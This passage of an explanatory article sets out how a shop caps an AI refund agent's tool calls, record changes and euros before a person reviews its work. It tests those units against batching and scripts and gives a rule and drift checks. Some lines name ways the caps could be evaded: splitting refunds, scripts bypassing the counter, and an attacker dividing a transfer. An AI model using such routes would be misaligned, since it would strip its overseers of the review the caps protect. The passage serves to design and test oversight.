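where m is the number of entries they disagree about, n is the number of answers from both people together, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of noes and yeses. If Mia and Tom each say yes to 5 of 20 entries and disagree about 2, then α = 1 − 39 × 2/(30 × 10) = 0.74. They agree on 90 per cent of the entries, but two people who both say no most of the time will often agree by luck.

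Real studies show the same gap. In *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, two trained coders agreed on the number of units in 92 per cent of 5,190 short answers. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.47, compared with 0.88 for sorting finished units into categories. *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016) describes free software that calculates several coefficients of this kind with margins of error, which matter for a log as short as Mia and Tom's.

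### The repackaging test

The other test checks whether the count depends on how the agent carries out the same task. The shop copies its database and connects the copy to test versions of its payment and mail services. It then has the agent refund 50 euros to each of 10 customers and email them, in three ways: with single calls, with one batch of refunds and one of emails, and with a script.

| Unit | Single calls | Batches | Script | Largest ÷ smallest |
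|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model responses | 21 | 2 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Tool calls | 20 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Service calls | 20 | 11 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Changed records | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Euros refunded | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1 |

Service calls vary because the payment service accepts a whole batch as one request, while the mail tool sends each message separately.

The shop should repeat the test with a larger job. With 40 customers, the ratio for tool calls rises from 20 to 80, so there is no limit to how much work an agent can fit under that cap. The ratio for service calls rises only to about 1.95. The ratios for changed records and euros stay at 1. If the ratio for changed records had varied, the likely cause would be a fault in the counter, such as a script that used another account.

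A final variation is to split one refund. Paying a customer 200 euros at once changes three records, while paying it in four parts with one email changes nine: four refunds, one email and four changes to the order. The total is 200 euros either way, so the agent can't save units by splitting. Mohammadi tried a harsher version, in which an attacker divided a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. Limits on each order let the full amount through, while the shared budget let through $459,000, however finely the attacker divided it.

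Tool calls can therefore stay in the rule only as a guard against loops, while changed records and euros limit the harm.

### A rule for the refund agent

1. These caps limit what the agent can pay out or change by mistake before a person looks, and stop it from repeating itself.
2. In any 24 hours, the agent may make 100 tool calls, change 90 records and refund 1,000 euros. It stops at whichever cap it reaches first.
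3. The software counts every tool call the model produces, including malformed and refused ones. The first 20 requests for approval or hand-overs to staff are free.
4. Each time the agent adds, alters or deletes a refund, an order or a message, it uses one record change. Undoing a change uses nothing and returns nothing. Log entries and automatic timestamps don't count. Changing any other record needs approval.
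5. Every refund counts at its full amount. A refund that takes one customer's total above 100 euros in 30 days needs approval, whatever is left of the quota.
6. All sessions, helper agents and scripts share the same totals.
7. Before sending a refund, the software reserves the amount and three record changes, for the refund, the order and the email. It releases them only if the refund certainly never started. A retry with the same request number is the same refund, though it is another tool call if the model makes it.
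8. At a cap, the software refuses the next action before it starts and names the cap. The agent may still report, ask for approval and hand over to staff. A manager may approve listed actions, which the software records separately without changing the caps.
9. In case of doubt, the higher count applies until a person decides.
10. The shop repeats both tests whenever the model, the tools or the database changes.

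### Forty refunds under the rule

When the script tries to refund 40 customers under this rule, the payment function rejects the twenty-first refund because the agent has reached the 1,000-euro cap. By then the agent has made 1 tool call and 60 record changes. The table shows what each cap would have done alone.

| Cap | The whole job needs | Customers refunded before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tool calls | 1 with the script, 80 with separate calls | 40 |
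| 90 record changes | 120 | 30 |
| 1,000 euros | 2,000 | 20 |

If the agent made separate calls, it would stop at the same customer. But a script that sends all the refunds first and crashes at the refusal would leave 20 customers with money and no email. The payment function should therefore return the refusal as a normal result that the script can handle, and the agent should check the emails before it reports.

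The caps are more useful together because each covers accidents that the others miss.

| What goes wrong | Tool calls | Record changes | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats one lookup all night | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A script overwrites 5,000 orders | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
| A script refunds 1 euro to each of 200 customers | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
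| A script refunds 90 euros to each of 20 customers | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
| The agent emails the customer list to a stranger | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The case in the last row needs limits on what the agent can read and whom it can email. The caps also apply equally to good and bad refunds. If the list of 40 customers is wrong, the shop loses 1,000 euros before anyone has to approve anything, and the agent could pay the other 20 customers the next day.

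### When to reset the numbers

The three caps go out of date for different reasons. The cap on tool calls depends on how the model works and what its tools can do. The cap on record changes depends on the design of the database. The cap on money depends on what the shop can afford to lose, so a new model is no reason to raise it.

Changing the model can greatly change how many tool calls an agent makes, even between versions from one company. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) compared how agents use tools over long series of tasks. Four models made almost the same number of calls to act on or query their surroundings, between 13.07 and 13.81 per task. But GPT-5.4 looked up its past records 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 looked them up 6.41 times. A cap of 100 on both kinds of call combined would allow about seven tasks with GPT-5.4 and about five with GPT-5.5.

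The number of calls a model makes in each response can also change. *FrogNano* (2026) followed a small coding model through successive rounds of training. The share of its tool-using steps that contained several calls was 32 per cent in the first round, 41 per cent in the second and 0.16 per cent in the third. A model that stops combining calls needs more responses for the same work, so a cap on model responses would restrict it much more.

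The shop shouldn't set the new cap on the first day after a change, because a cap based on that day would probably be too loose a week later. Across the 20 models in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, agents averaged 10.72 rounds of tool use per task before a change in their surroundings, 12.70 on the first task the change affected, and 11.21 by the fourth.

Sometimes a model changes without an announcement. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used GPT-4o to evaluate an agent's work. A strong effect in May 2026 disappeared in all eight repeats in June, although the researchers called the same dated version of the model. They consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. This is one case, and it did not involve counting tool calls, but it is a good reason to run the repackaging test on a schedule,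 even when the model's name stays the same.

Between tests, the logs can show that a unit has drifted.

| Sign in the logs | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| More record changes per tool call | The agent puts more work into each call |
| More refunds per customer, each of them smaller | The agent splits refunds |
| More tool calls per finished job | The model or a tool works differently |
| Refunds at the payment service that the shop's counter lacks | A script bypasses the counter |
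| Reservations that stay unsettled for days | A service no longer confirms results |
| More complaints and reversals at the same counts | The units no longer track harm |

Suppose the agent changed 45 records on a typical day in both March and May, but used 60 tool calls in March and only 9 in May. It does the same amount of work, so the caps on records and money can stay. But the cap of 100 calls, which a loop would have reached in March after less than two normal days' worth of calls, now allows about eleven days' worth. To stop a loop after less than two days' worth again, the shop would have to lower that cap to about 15.
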